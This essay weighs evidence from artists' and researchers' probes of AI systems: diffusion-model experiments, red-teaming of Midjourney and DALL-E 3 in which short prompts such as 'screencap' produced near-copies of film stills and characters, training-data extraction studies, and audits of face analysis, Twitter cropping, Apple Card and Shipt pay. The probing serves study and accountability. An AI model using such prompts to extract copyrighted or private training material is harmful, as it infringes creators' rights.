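
Lyons's second complaint, set out line by line in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), was that Crawford and Paglen had described JAFFE inaccurately. They used it as their main illustration of how a training dataset works. They wrote that its purpose was to help machines recognise emotions, and that it rested on assumptions such as a fixed link between a woman's expression and her "true emotional state". Lyons replied that his team had wanted to test a mathematical model of how people see faces. Sixty Japanese women rated each picture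 for six expressions, and the team compared their ratings with the model's output. The instructions that came with the pictures warned that the expressions were always a mixture.

Lyons is plainly right about the dataset's purpose, and anyone could have read his documents. The artists have a better case about its later use. Lyons accepts that JAFFE became a standard test for programs that classify expressions, and he co-authored the first study that used it that way. He also admits that people who skipped the instructions might mistake the labels for emotions. Crawford and Paglen's criticism would have been reasonable if they had aimed it at those people instead of at the dataset's makers.

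They also missed the best evidence against the idea that a machine can read emotions from a face, which came from the team their essay accused of believing it. When volunteers posed fear, the observers gave "fear" the highest rating for only a quarter of the pictures. In a later study of the same photographs, 82% of Japanese participants recognised one woman's pose as anger, but only 34% of Americans did.

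Lyons declares his stake in the dispute, and his second article is fierce, comparing the essay's account of JAFFE to the Piltdown hoax. He reports that Crawford and Paglen never admitted errors and republished the essay almost unchanged in 2021. He says one of the journals involved, *AI & Society*, retracted it from its website that summer, but he does not say why.

### Have I Been Trained?

ImageNet Roulette showed visitors how a program classified their faces, but not whether anyone had trained a program on them. In September 2022 Spawning, a company co-founded by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, opened the website Have I Been Trained? to address that second question. It let people search LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image links with captions that a German non-profit had released that year. Developers of image generators were already using parts of the list.

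Ars Technica reported that an artist who goes by Lapine searched for her own face and found two photographs her doctor had taken in 2013. She had signed a form that allowed their use only in her medical file. The doctor had since died, and she didn't know how the pictures had reached the web.

The match proved that the dataset linked to private medical photographs, but not that any image generator had learned enough from these two to reproduce them. Removing the photographs was complicated because LAION-5B held only their web addresses. Deleting the entries from the dataset would leave the photographs online, and deleting the photographs from the website that hosted them would not remove copies already downloaded for training.

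## What have artists found in image generators and chatbots?

Have I Been Trained? let people search a list of training images, but it couldn't show what a program had learned from them. Other artists have tested image generators directly by typing in unusual requests and studying the resulting pictures. Their best-supported finding is that commercial generators produced near-copies of film stills, although researchers had already found copying in other generators. Some other results are stranger, but the artists' explanations for them are mostly guesses.

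### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2 are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise, a random speckle like the static on an old television. Engineers call it Gaussian noise because its values follow a bell curve. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes these programs as "nothing more than image denoisers".

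During training, developers mix noise into a picture and have the program predict the noise they added:

noisy picture = √*a* × original picture + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The value of *a* sets how much of the original picture remains. When *a* is 1, the picture is untouched; when it is 0.5, the picture and the noise have equal weight; and when it is 0, only noise is left. The developers measure the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise, and adjust the program to reduce this difference. They repeat this for millions of pictures at many levels of noise.

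Generating a new picture starts with noise alone:

1. The software fills a frame with random noise. A number called the seed determines exactly which noise.
2. A language encoder turns the user's request, known as a prompt, into numbers that the denoising program takes in along with the frame.
3. The program predicts which part of the frame is noise, and the software removes some of it. There is no original underneath, so the prediction depends on what the program learned from captioned pictures.
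4. The software adds a little fresh noise and repeats the third step on the cleaner frame, often dozens of times, until a picture remains.

In *Einstein Gazing at the Water*, the artist Eryk Salvaggio used the same starting noise for "small cat" and "small dog" and got two animals with similar fur patterns. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, the software should produce the same picture again, so an artist who publishes all four lets other people repeat the experiment.

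### Asking for noise

Salvaggio typed "Gaussian noise" into a diffusion model to see what it would do when asked for what it normally removes. The pictures had bands, stripes and a recurring weave like an extreme close-up of an old sweater instead of static, according to *Writing Noise into Noise*, a post in his newsletter, Cybernetic Forests.

He considered three explanations. The program might be stuck in a loop, removing noise and writing it back in. It might be drawing whatever it had learned to associate with the phrase. Or it might be unable to draw static, which consists of single pixels, because these programs handled fine detail badly, as their drawings of hands showed.

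Salvaggio looked up the phrase in the training data and found mostly charts. His pictures contained none, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. Adding "Gaussian noise" to "human body" made the bodies disappear, as an error might, but adding it to "human hands" still produced hands, mixed with the weave. He wrote that this made him "extra cautious about what to believe".

He was still cautious in August 2023. While showing work with the artists' group ARRG! at the hacker convention DEF CON, he told an audience that he didn't know what was happening. He was much surer in *Einstein Gazing at the Water*, where he wrote that an internal vision system checks whether the picture matches the prompt but never corrects it, because noise already looks like noise. In his view, this "circumvents the training data".

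That explanation doesn't fit the standard account of diffusion that Nasr and colleagues give, in which the encoded prompt goes into the denoising program and no separate part of the system inspects and approves the picture. The program can't bypass its training data either, because it learned how to remove noise from that data. Salvaggio's one new piece of evidence was that the trick failed in Public Diffusion, a model that does not use the vision system he had in mind. But Public Diffusion had also learned from different pictures, about 12 million in the public domain, and that could equally explain the failure.

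Salvaggio could help separate these explanations by running the same seeds with the prompt "Gaussian noise", with a nonsense phrase and with no prompt. If the weave appeared every time, asking for noise would not be the cause.

Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, added noise to a picture, had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it without a prompt, and repeated the process on the result for up to 10,000 rounds. Adding only a little noise each time produced almost blank frames or simple oscillating patterns. When they added much more, the loop settled on pictures from the training data. One run stayed for more than 2,000 rounds on a room with a yellow chair, a template that online shops use to display wall art.

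Salvaggio made each picture in a single run from a prompt, so this did not test his theory. The oscillating patterns make it more plausible that a loop could produce abstract textures, but the yellow chair is a good reason to doubt that a loop would escape the training data.

Salvaggio has kept using the effect, which is just as useful to him as an artist whatever causes it. His *Moth Glitch*, which was in the programme of the Athens digital arts festival ADAF (2025), combines the noise patterns with toy-like moths, a reference to the insects of the original "computer bug".

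### Typical people and sensual noise

Salvaggio also asked for pictures of national types. The notes for his DEF CON talk, Cybernetic Forests' *The Algorithmic Resistance Research Group (ARRG!)*, describe images of Americans with cowboy hats, flags and a giant cup. The prompt "typical British person" produced one elderly white man after another, and he says the results were very similar each time.

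A handful of pictures is enough to show that the generator doesn't depict Britons in proportion to the population. If one Briton in ten were an elderly white man, which is probably too high, four Britons picked at random would all be elderly white men only about once in 10,000 attempts. But Salvaggio asked for a *typical* Briton, and a human illustrator might have drawn the same old man. A fairer test would leave out "typical" and ask for, say, a British person waiting for a bus.

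Salvaggio calls these generators stereotyping machines and blames the captions people write online. He found some evidence for this in training pictures labelled "American", which showed the same hats, flags and cup. He gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether the generator copied an imbalance in the data or made it worse. Developers can also overcorrect. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones.

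His third experiment began by accident. DreamStudio, a website for using Stable Diffusion, blurred any picture that its filter classed as violent or erotic, including some of his abstract noise. He collected the blurred pictures, made more by adding words about sensuality to the prompt, and joined them into a silent video called *Sensual Noise*.

The filter was plainly raising false alarms, but identifying the cause depends partly on the wording of the prompt, which differs between accounts. The DEF CON notes give "Gaussian Noise, Sensual Bodies", the exhibition page of the Algorithmic Resistance Research Group (2023) gives "sensual noise", and Salvaggio (2023), in *Sensual Noise (2023)*, gives "Gaussian Noise, Human Sensuality". Words such as "sensual" might have affected the picture or the filter, so the better evidence is Salvaggio's statement that the filter also flagged many pictures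 he had made with "Gaussian Noise" alone.

He suggests that the series visualises what a machine finds sensual. That is a guess, and the filter may simply have misclassified pictures unlike those it was trained on. Running the filter on a few hundred abstract paintings would give some idea of which explanation is right.

### Loab

In April 2022 the artist Steph Maj Swanson, who also works as Supercomposite, asked an image generator for the opposite of Marlon Brando. She used a negative prompt, which steers the software away from a description, and got a logo with the letters "DIGITA PNTICS". She then asked for the opposite of the logo, wondering whether it would be Brando. According to PC Gamer's *AI image generator births the horrific 'first cryptid of the latent space'*, which quotes her account, she got several pictures of "the same devastated-looking older woman", with red patches on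 her cheeks. Swanson called her Loab, after a word that appeared in one of the pictures.

Swanson then prompted the generator without text, using only pictures of Loab combined with other pictures, such as one of a glass tunnel. Many of the results were gory, and Loab's face kept reappearing. Swanson told this as a horror story on Twitter that September, and it went viral.

Loab's recurring face is easier to explain than the gore. A generator that starts from a picture of a woman will tend to draw that woman again. A negative prompt steers every picture away from the same description, so different seeds may well produce similar faces. Swanson guessed that the gore appeared because the program had learned to associate Loab's face with violent pictures. Critics accused her of stigmatising disability. She replied that Loab looked like an average person, "just really sad", and that people were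 right to criticise the AI for the association.

Outsiders can't check Swanson's story. She did not name the generator because she didn't want to start a trend of making gory pictures with it. Her two opening prompts are public, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* (2022) repeats a warning from the technology site CNET that the specific prompts behind the images had not been made public. Repeating the first step exactly would require the same model version, settings and seeds. Without the seeds, somebody who tried the prompts and got a different woman couldn't tell whether Swanson had been lucky or the model had changed.

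A reader would also need to know how many pictures Swanson discarded. The Algorithmic Resistance Research Group claims on its exhibition page that the AI could reproduce Loab "more consistently than most celebrities", but gives no figures. Swanson could easily have tested this by generating 100 pictures of Loab and 100 of each of several actors, then asking strangers how many in each set showed the same person.

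Swanson has since stopped working with image generators, which she called "very frustrating and very limiting" in an interview reported in PetaPixel's *AI Image Pioneer Behind Infamous ‘Loab’ Character Quits Industry* (2024). If the company behind the generator has withdrawn the 2022 version, she may not be able to repeat the experiment.

### Film stills from Midjourney

In December 2023, Reid Southen, a concept artist who worked on *The Hunger Games* and *The Matrix Resurrections*, tried a new version of Midjourney and got a picture that closely resembled a famous still from *Joker*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the picture the next day and called the experiment red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its flaws.

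Marcus and Southen then worked together. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which they published in January 2024, describes three kinds of prompt. Some named a film. Others described a character without naming the character or the film, and Midjourney still drew Darth Vader and the Mandalorian. The third kind asked for film-like frames without naming anything, and even the single word "screencap" produced images that closely resembled frames from real films. DALL-E 3, an OpenAI generator that they used through Microsoft's Bing, drew trademarked characters when they asked only for "animated toys".

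The prompts without character names are the most worrying because, unlike someone who types "Darth Vader", someone who asks for animated toys may publish another company's character without realising it.

Marcus and Southen found hundreds of examples in two weeks, but they don't say how many attempts this took. They call near-copies of text made by language models "existence proofs", which don't show how often copying happens. The same is true of their pictures and of the books copied from Amazon. Other people got similar results. The Decoder, a technology site, made pictures of Gandalf, two of them close to the film version, and Marcus reports that a writer at Tom's Hardware replicated the gist of the findings.

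The pictures are strong evidence that Midjourney trained on copyrighted images, but they don't show that it trained on the films themselves. It could have trained on the stills, posters and photographs of merchandise that are all over the web. One of the pictures that Marcus and Southen matched turned out to resemble a publicity photograph of a toy, not a frame from the film.

Midjourney closed Southen's account on the day he posted his first results, and deleted his history. It also banned the new accounts he opened to finish the work, without refunding his subscriptions. Just before Christmas, it added a rule against using the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others".

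Marcus called the first ban retaliation and saw "consciousness of guilt" in it. The timing suggests that the company was reacting to Southen's posts. Midjourney could also have argued that he was deliberately producing infringing pictures, since its terms already mentioned infringement. But banning him did nothing to stop other customers from getting the same pictures by accident. The new rule would also discourage anyone who wanted to check whether the company had fixed the problem.

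### Who found the copying first?

Marcus and Southen acknowledge that researchers had shown that image generators copy their training pictures about a year before Southen did. Just before publication, they came across related work by Nicholas Carlini, one of Nasr's co-authors.

In the earliest of these studies, *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (December 2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 captions chosen at random from part of its training data. They compared the results with 12 million training pictures, looking for objects or backgrounds that appeared in both. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.88%, scored above the threshold at which the researchers began to see significant copying. Prompts containing "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced the same sofa about a fifth of the time.

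A month later, Nasr and colleagues used a much stricter definition, which required the whole picture to be almost identical to a training picture. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly the same as each other, the researchers checked for a match in the training data. They confirmed 94 copies by measurement and 109 when they also judged by eye.

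| | Generator | Prompts | What counted as copying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues, December 2022 | Stable Diffusion | 9,000 random captions from the training data | An object or background from a training picture | About 170 close matches |
| Nasr and colleagues, January 2023 | Stable Diffusion | Captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures | An almost identical picture | 94 copies, or 109 including those judged by eye |
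| Nasr and colleagues, January 2023 | Imagen, from Google | Captions of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures | An almost identical picture | 23 copies |
| Marcus and Southen, January 2024 | Midjourney and DALL-E 3 | Short prompts, number not given | A recognisable frame or character | Hundreds of examples |

The strict definition gives one copy for every 3,200 captions, far below 1.88%, even though Nasr and colleagues chose captions that made copying more likely. A borrowed sofa under a new painting counts as copying in the first study but not in the second. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary user would see a copy. Somepalli and colleagues searched less than 0.6% of the training data, so they must have missed copies, but they also took their prompts from the training data, which may have produced more copies than everyday requests would.

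Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen copied more than Stable Diffusion did. Comparing Imagen's 23 in 1,000 with Stable Diffusion's 109 in 350,000 isn't quite fair, because the longer list includes many pictures with fewer duplicates. They made a better comparison by trying to extract unusual pictures, and got 3 of 500 from Imagen but none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion.

Marcus and Southen's main contribution was to test newer commercial products with prompts that customers might type. Midjourney had not disclosed its training data, so outsiders could not search it as researchers had searched Stable Diffusion's.

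They also counted resemblances that the strict definition excludes. Nasr and colleagues got a recognisable Barack Obama from Stable Diffusion but did not count it as a copy because it matched no single photograph. Many of Southen's images of Darth Vader would not count either. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that copyright law may apply a different test. Anyone may draw a video-game plumber, but a picture recognisable as a particular company's plumber can infringe copyright even in a new pose. Copying a training picture, on the other hand, doesn't always infringe it.

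### Does the copying persist?

Midjourney was still producing images of copyrighted characters in 2025, when Disney sued it. The programmer Simon Willison says most of the 110-page complaint consists of example pictures, and he calls the behaviour "very easy to demonstrate". A complaint gives only one side's case, but these examples are much like Southen's.

Video generators seem to make fewer exact copies than image generators. *VMDT* (2025), a set of tests for video models, reports an average similarity to training material of about 0.24, compared with about 0.7 for image generators. A few videos can still be close copies even when the average is low, and one model's video retained the letters "sh" from a Shutterstock watermark. Users can also supply a film frame and have the software animate it, which *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) describes as a growing risk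 that researchers have studied relatively little.

### Captions, chatbots and people posing as machines

*From Studio to Study* (Bussey and Ugarte, 2026) describes X. A. Li's installation *Consensus*, which ran ready-made programs for counting crowds and captioning pictures on a museum's galleries. The programs often described visitors incorrectly, and people could compare the descriptions with the room they were standing in.

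This is a better test than Loab or the noise pictures, because everybody present knows the right answer. But Bussey and Ugarte don't name the programs or say how often they were wrong, so readers can't tell whether newer ones make the same mistakes. In Matt Richardson's *Descriptive Camera* (2012), which Grba discusses, a paid worker on Mechanical Turk described each photograph and the camera printed the description. Having people describe the museum's pictures too would show which errors come from the software and which from an unclear picture.

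Grba also describes Jonas Eltes's *Lost in Computation* (2017), in which a Swedish-speaking chatbot and an Italian-speaking one hold an endless conversation through Google Translate. Because the work tests three systems at once, the audience can't tell whether a chatbot or the translation is at fault when the conversation stops making sense. The work also can't be used to judge current chatbots, which are far more capable.

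Several recent works are more concerned with people's behaviour than with the software. Dorothy Santos based her game *The Cyborg's Prosody* on the programs that train Filipino call-centre workers to lose their accents. Players have to imitate Santos's mother pronouncing Tagalog words, and some felt uncomfortable because their imitations seemed racist to them. Santos told the panel that these reactions interested her more than the machine learning.

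In Lauren Lee McCarthy's *AUTO*, a person pretends to be the AI in a simulated self-driving car, writes a song about the passengers' destination, and doesn't let the car move until they sing along. Mihir Maroju's website *Your AI Slop Bores Me*, launched in March 2026, also has people stand in for an AI, by passing questions meant for a chatbot to other visitors. *AUTO* can show how much passengers will do for a voice they take to be a machine, but not how a real self-driving car would treat them.

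## Do striking examples hold up when they are measured?

Marcus and Southen did not measure how often Midjourney copied film stills, but in four other well-known cases somebody measured the problem after the first example. Tests confirmed large errors in programs that analyse faces, though in a different task from the one that had first gone wrong. There was a modest racial gap in how Twitter cropped photographs, and a large minority of the delivery workers who shared their records had their pay cut. A regulator investigated Apple's credit card and found no unlawful sex discrimination.

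### What one failure proves

Suppose a program fails once in every 100,000 uses, and a million people each use it once. The chance that at least one of them sees it fail is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

If the program failed one time in three, the chance would be even closer to 100%. Either way, somebody would have a screenshot to post. The screenshot proves that the program can fail, but it is almost equally likely to appear whether the fault is very rare or very common, so it hardly helps anyone tell how often the program fails.

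By contrast, if one person agrees beforehand to try the program once and report the result either way, a failure is about 33,000 times more likely with the common fault than with the rare one. So the same failure can be strong evidence or nearly worthless, depending on how many successes went unreported.

### From a white mask to 1,270 politicians

Buolamwini's white mask demonstration, which grew out of trouble with an art project, concerned face detection. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) instead tested gender classification, in which a program labels a face as male or female.

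"Gender Shades" used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using a six-point scale, which the researchers split into "lighter" and "darker" halves. In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through programs that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ offered to software developers. The test was fairly easy because politicians usually face the camera and hold still for official portraits.

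All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. The table also includes a repeat test from August 2018, which added two companies.

| Program | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 0.3% wrong | 34.7% wrong | 17.0% wrong |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |
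| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |

The error rates of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men are often quoted together, but the first is from IBM's program and the second from Face++'s. Pairing them doesn't exaggerate the gap, since IBM's own error rate for lighter-skinned men was even lower. IBM's program misclassified about 94 of roughly 270 darker-skinned women and one of about 385 lighter-skinned men. If the women had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for their error rate would run from about 29% to 40%, so chance can't explain the difference.

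The paper defines its error rate as "1 − PPV", which normally means the share of a program's answers that are wrong. But most readers have taken the figures to be the share of each group that the program got wrong, and the totals add up only if they are read that way.

Poor photographs were another possible explanation, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and the members of parliament had the widest range of skin types. The three programs still misclassified between 24% and 36% of the darker-skinned women. None misclassified any of the lighter-skinned women, though there were only about 27.

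The mask, however, demonstrates a different failure from the one the study measured. It shows a program failing to find a face, and the 2018 repeat test left out any picture in which that happened. The study is good evidence that commercial face analysis worked badly for women who looked like Buolamwini, but it doesn't show how often a program failed to detect their faces.

Buolamwini followed the study with *AI, Ain't I a Woman?*, a film in which she recites a poem while commercial programs mislabel famous Black women. She presents it as an evocative audit. Nobody could estimate an error rate from the film, since it shows pictures that the programs got wrong, but no estimate was needed because the rates were already public.

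### Did naming the companies work?

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly the following February. All three released new versions between 66 and 190 days after receiving the paper. When Buolamwini and a colleague repeated the test that August, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, did worse than all three.

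This fits the idea that public embarrassment makes companies fix things, but doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from a worse starting point. IBM also replaced its program in only 66 days, so it may have been working on the new version before the paper arrived.

A company could also have tuned its program to this set of politicians. The researchers had not given the companies the photographs, but they had described in their paper how to collect them. IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate in the repeat test. IBM had counted only the answers to which its program assigned at least 99% confidence, which is reasonable if customers know to discard the rest.

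*Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) reports that two years after *Gender Shades*, a larger team that included Gebru found no significant differences by sex or skin colour in the systems from the first study. But differences remained in other tasks, such as judging whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition programs in 2019 and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

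### Twitter's cropped photographs

On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague. He was showing that Zoom's software failed to recognise his colleague's face, as Shen and colleagues explain, but Twitter's preview cut the colleague out as well. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) report in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* that changing the order of the two men made no difference. Other users placed Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a tall image, so the preview could fit only one of them. It showed McConnell whether he was at the top or the bottom.

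Twitter's program scored each point in a picture by how likely it was to draw a person's eye, then cropped around the highest-scoring point. A tiny difference in score was enough to decide who appeared, and the same picture always gave the same result. Swapping the positions of Obama and McConnell was a sensible check because it ruled out a preference for the top of the image. However, repeating the test with the same two photographs still tests only one pair of faces, no matter how many people do it.

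One user ran a better experiment, with 92 trials and photographs from a standard research collection. The program picked the Black face more often than the white one, the opposite of what the viral pictures suggested. But a sample that small has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the experiment didn't settle the question.

Twitter's own researchers then ran a much larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They paired photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database, side by side 10,000 times for each combination of groups and recorded which person the program picked. It picked women more often than men and, by a smaller margin, white people more often than Black people. When a white woman appeared beside a Black man, it picked her 63.5% of the time.

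An unbiased program would have picked the woman about half the time, so the bias was real, but it was far smaller than McConnell's winning every time had suggested. The gap between men and women was larger than the racial gap, although most of the outcry had been about race.

The racial gap also depended on the set-up. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of joining them, Black men scored higher than white men, and white women's advantage over Black women shrank. The researchers suspect contrast was responsible, because most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. The 92-trial experiment used plain white backgrounds, which would explain why its results favoured Black faces. The researchers call this explanation speculative, but it accounts for the results better than a fixed preference for white people does.

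The reported margin of error, one percentage point, accounts only for chance in how the photographs were paired. The smallest group had 213 photographs, so each appeared in about 47 of the 10,000 pairings in each comparison. A different set of 213 celebrities could have changed the result by more than one point.

Another complaint held up less well. Users had noticed crops that showed women's bodies instead of their heads, including one of a news picture of two women and two men that cut off both women's heads. Yee and colleagues checked 100 celebrity portraits of each sex and found at most three crops per group that missed the head, usually because of a number on a sports shirt or a badge. The sample is small, and celebrity portraits are not typical of what people post, but the check found no sign that the program treated women differently from men in this respect.

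The researchers worked for Twitter and were testing its product, which is a good reason for caution. But they published their code and reported a bias that Twitter would presumably have preferred not to have. Twitter had already promised in October 2020 to rely less on the program, and stopped using it to crop photographs in May 2021. Yee and colleagues supported its removal because they thought people should decide how to crop their own pictures, whatever the program's error rate.

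Later in 2021 Twitter held a "bias bounty", a contest that invited outsiders to look for further harms in the cropping program. Entrants found biases against elderly, disabled and heavy people and against Arabic script, according to Geiger and colleagues. None of these were in the original complaints, which concerned skin colour and women's bodies. The entrants had the program's code, so they could test as many pictures as they liked without waiting for Twitter to crop them. The findings came too late to help Twitter's users, but other companies that crop pictures the same way could still learn from them.

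### Apple Card

On 7 November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property together. Steve Wozniak, one of Apple's founders, said he too had received a much better offer than his wife. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

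Unlike the matched pairs in the housing audits, Hansson and his wife had not been matched on the things a lender looks at. New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), investigated the complaints. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) explains that couples who complained usually had different credit scores, even if they shared bank accounts. One spouse might be the only one named on the mortgage, or have several credit cards while the other had one.

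Apple Card's rules made such differences easier to see. Many cards let a customer add a spouse as an authorised user, who shares the same credit limit. Apple Card didn't, so spouses had to apply separately and could compare the limits they were given.

NYDFS analysed the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints. It used regression to compare men and women while allowing for differences in factors such as income and credit score, and found that those with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator, and found no unlawful reason in the bank's answers.

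NYDFS found no evidence that Goldman Sachs had engaged in disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating women worse, or in unlawful disparate impact, in which a rule that doesn't mention sex still harms one sex more. Banking Dive summarised the result as a finding that Goldman Sachs did not *intentionally* discriminate, which covers only the first.

Even so, equal treatment of people with equal credit histories can leave women with much less credit than men. Suppose a bank gives a limit of $20,000 to people with long credit histories and $5,000 to everyone else. If 70 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have long histories, the average limit is $15,500 for men and $11,000 for women. A regression that controls for credit history will show no difference between the sexes, even though women's average limit is 29% lower. Whether that is fair depends on whether long histories predict repayment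 and on why fewer women have them.

NYDFS's finding is compatible with a gap of this kind. The regulator acknowledged that women in the United States still generally qualify for less credit than white men, and at a higher cost. It said its Apple Card findings did not prove that access to credit was equal, and called for stronger laws on credit scoring and discrimination. In April 2026 it reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break New York law, according to Orrick's *NYDFS reiterates companies’ fair lending obligations under state banking laws* (2026).

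Li and colleagues quote the journalist Liz O'Sullivan, who had "no doubt" that the card's algorithm discriminated and thought the regulator's method fell far short of modern standards. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis without the bank's data, so her complaint about the method should be answered properly. But O'Sullivan didn't have the data either, and a regression on nearly 400,000 applicants is much better evidence than her confidence that the algorithm discriminated.

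Hansson had also complained that an Apple Card agent couldn't explain the difference in limits, and NYDFS agreed that the bank had been poorly prepared to explain its decisions. American law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but not when they offer a low limit. The bank had also made customers wait six months before they could appeal, but it dropped this rule within days of the complaints.

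### Shipt's new pay formula

Shipt, a grocery delivery company that Target owns, used to pay its workers $5 an order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods. A $50 order paid $8.75 before tips. In early 2020 the company began moving workers to a new formula without publishing the details. The new formula would consider factors including how busy a shop was and how bad the traffic was, according to Marketplace's *An algorithm determines gig workers’ pay — and they don’t like it* (2020), which reported on a protest by workers that July.

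Some workers thought their pay had fallen and began to pool screenshots of their pay histories. Organisers first copied the figures into a spreadsheet by hand, which took many hours. Coworker.org, a non-profit that supports workers, then teamed up with Dan Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT, who built a program to read screenshots sent by text message. Anyone who sent in at least ten orders could use it to see how their pay had changed.

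In *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) analysed 5,271 orders from 140 workers. The old formula was public, so they could compare what Shipt paid for each order with what it would have paid before the change. They also had to remove software errors that would have looked like pay cuts, because the software sometimes dropped a digit and turned a $16 payment into $6.

Average pay per order rose by 57 cents, but 41% of the workers earned less per order than they would have under the old formula, and half of those workers lost at least 10%. The same people tended to lose week after week, so a run of bad orders doesn't fully explain the losses. A company that looked only at the average and a worker who had lost 10% could honestly have disagreed about whether pay had risen.

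The 41% figure covers only the workers who took part, out of about 200,000 at Shipt. Organisers recruited the volunteers through social media and workers' forums, where people who had lost money were probably more likely to respond. If they were twice as likely to join as other workers, the true share with a pay cut would be about 26%. Coworker.org omitted this caveat from its headline, *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*. The project had started publishing early, and a first analysis by the MIT Media Lab used records from just 94 workers.

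Shipt had said the new formula would match pay more closely to effort. The screenshots couldn't test this, because they didn't record how far a worker had driven or how long the shopping took. Some of the workers who lost money may have been doing easier orders. *Gig2Gether* (2025) argues more broadly that collecting only wage figures gives a narrow view of workers' problems.

Calacci and Pentland also estimated that 35% of shifts paid less than the state's minimum wage. This estimate is much weaker than the comparison of pay formulas because they had to assume that people worked without a break from their first delivery of the day to their last, and they left out tips, which averaged about $10 an order.

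### Which examples held up?

The complaints that held up best when measured rested on good comparisons. A Shipt worker could compare the old and new pay for the same order, and Buolamwini could sit in front of the same camera with and without a mask. Other comparisons were weaker, because Hansson compared two people with different credit files and Twitter's users compared photographs that differed in contrast and background as well as race.

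Narrow claims were also easier to confirm. "My pay went down" needs evidence about only one person, and the records could confirm it even though average pay had risen. Hansson's claim that the card was sexist needed evidence about women in general, which he did not have. Buolamwini collected evidence about other women before publishing a claim about them.

The number of people who joined in was a poor guide to whether a complaint was correct. Many Twitter users tested the same pair of politicians, and many of the couples who complained about Apple Card may have had the same kind of difference in their credit files. Li and colleagues studied 17,984 tweets about four cases, including Twitter's cropping and Apple Card, and concluded that sharing and outrage seemed especially important for getting a response from companies and governments. That may explain why Apple Card was investigated within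 days, but sharing and outrage have no bearing on whether the complaint was correct.

The results also varied with who did the measuring. Outside researchers studied face analysis and Shipt, and largely confirmed the complaints. Twitter's employees and a government regulator studied the other two cases, and found less than the complaints had alleged. Four cases are too few to show whether this difference comes from the complaints or from the people who checked them. Yee and colleagues published their code, which makes their result easier to trust than one that depends on a bank's private records.

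The four cases are also unusual because somebody measured them. Li and colleagues describe complaints about Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs in the style of old European paintings. Some users said it turned people of colour white. The developer apologised in the app's description and said the program had learned mostly from portraits of Europeans. The complaint may be as sound as Buolamwini's, but it attracted little press coverage, and the problem was still there when Li and colleagues wrote their paper.

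## What did this work find that formal audits missed, and why?

Complaints like the one about Portrait AI seldom reach the academic literature on audits, which has strong habits about what to test. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, screened more than 500 papers and found 62 that audited an algorithm in public use. He sorted them by the main fault they looked for:

- **Distortion (29 audits):** the system gives a misleading picture of the world, for example through politically slanted search results.
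- **Discrimination (21):** it treats some groups of people worse than others.
- **Misjudgement (7):** it simply gets things wrong.
- **Exploitation (5):** it misuses personal information or other people's work.

Thirty of the 62 audits tested Google, and 25 tested some kind of search. Only eight tested recommender systems, five tested programs that analyse pictures, and none tested TikTok. Harvey, Southen and the makers of Have I Been Trained? worked on exploitation, the fault that academics studied least. All five academic studies of exploitation concerned search engines or advertising, so none dealt with photographs in a training dataset.

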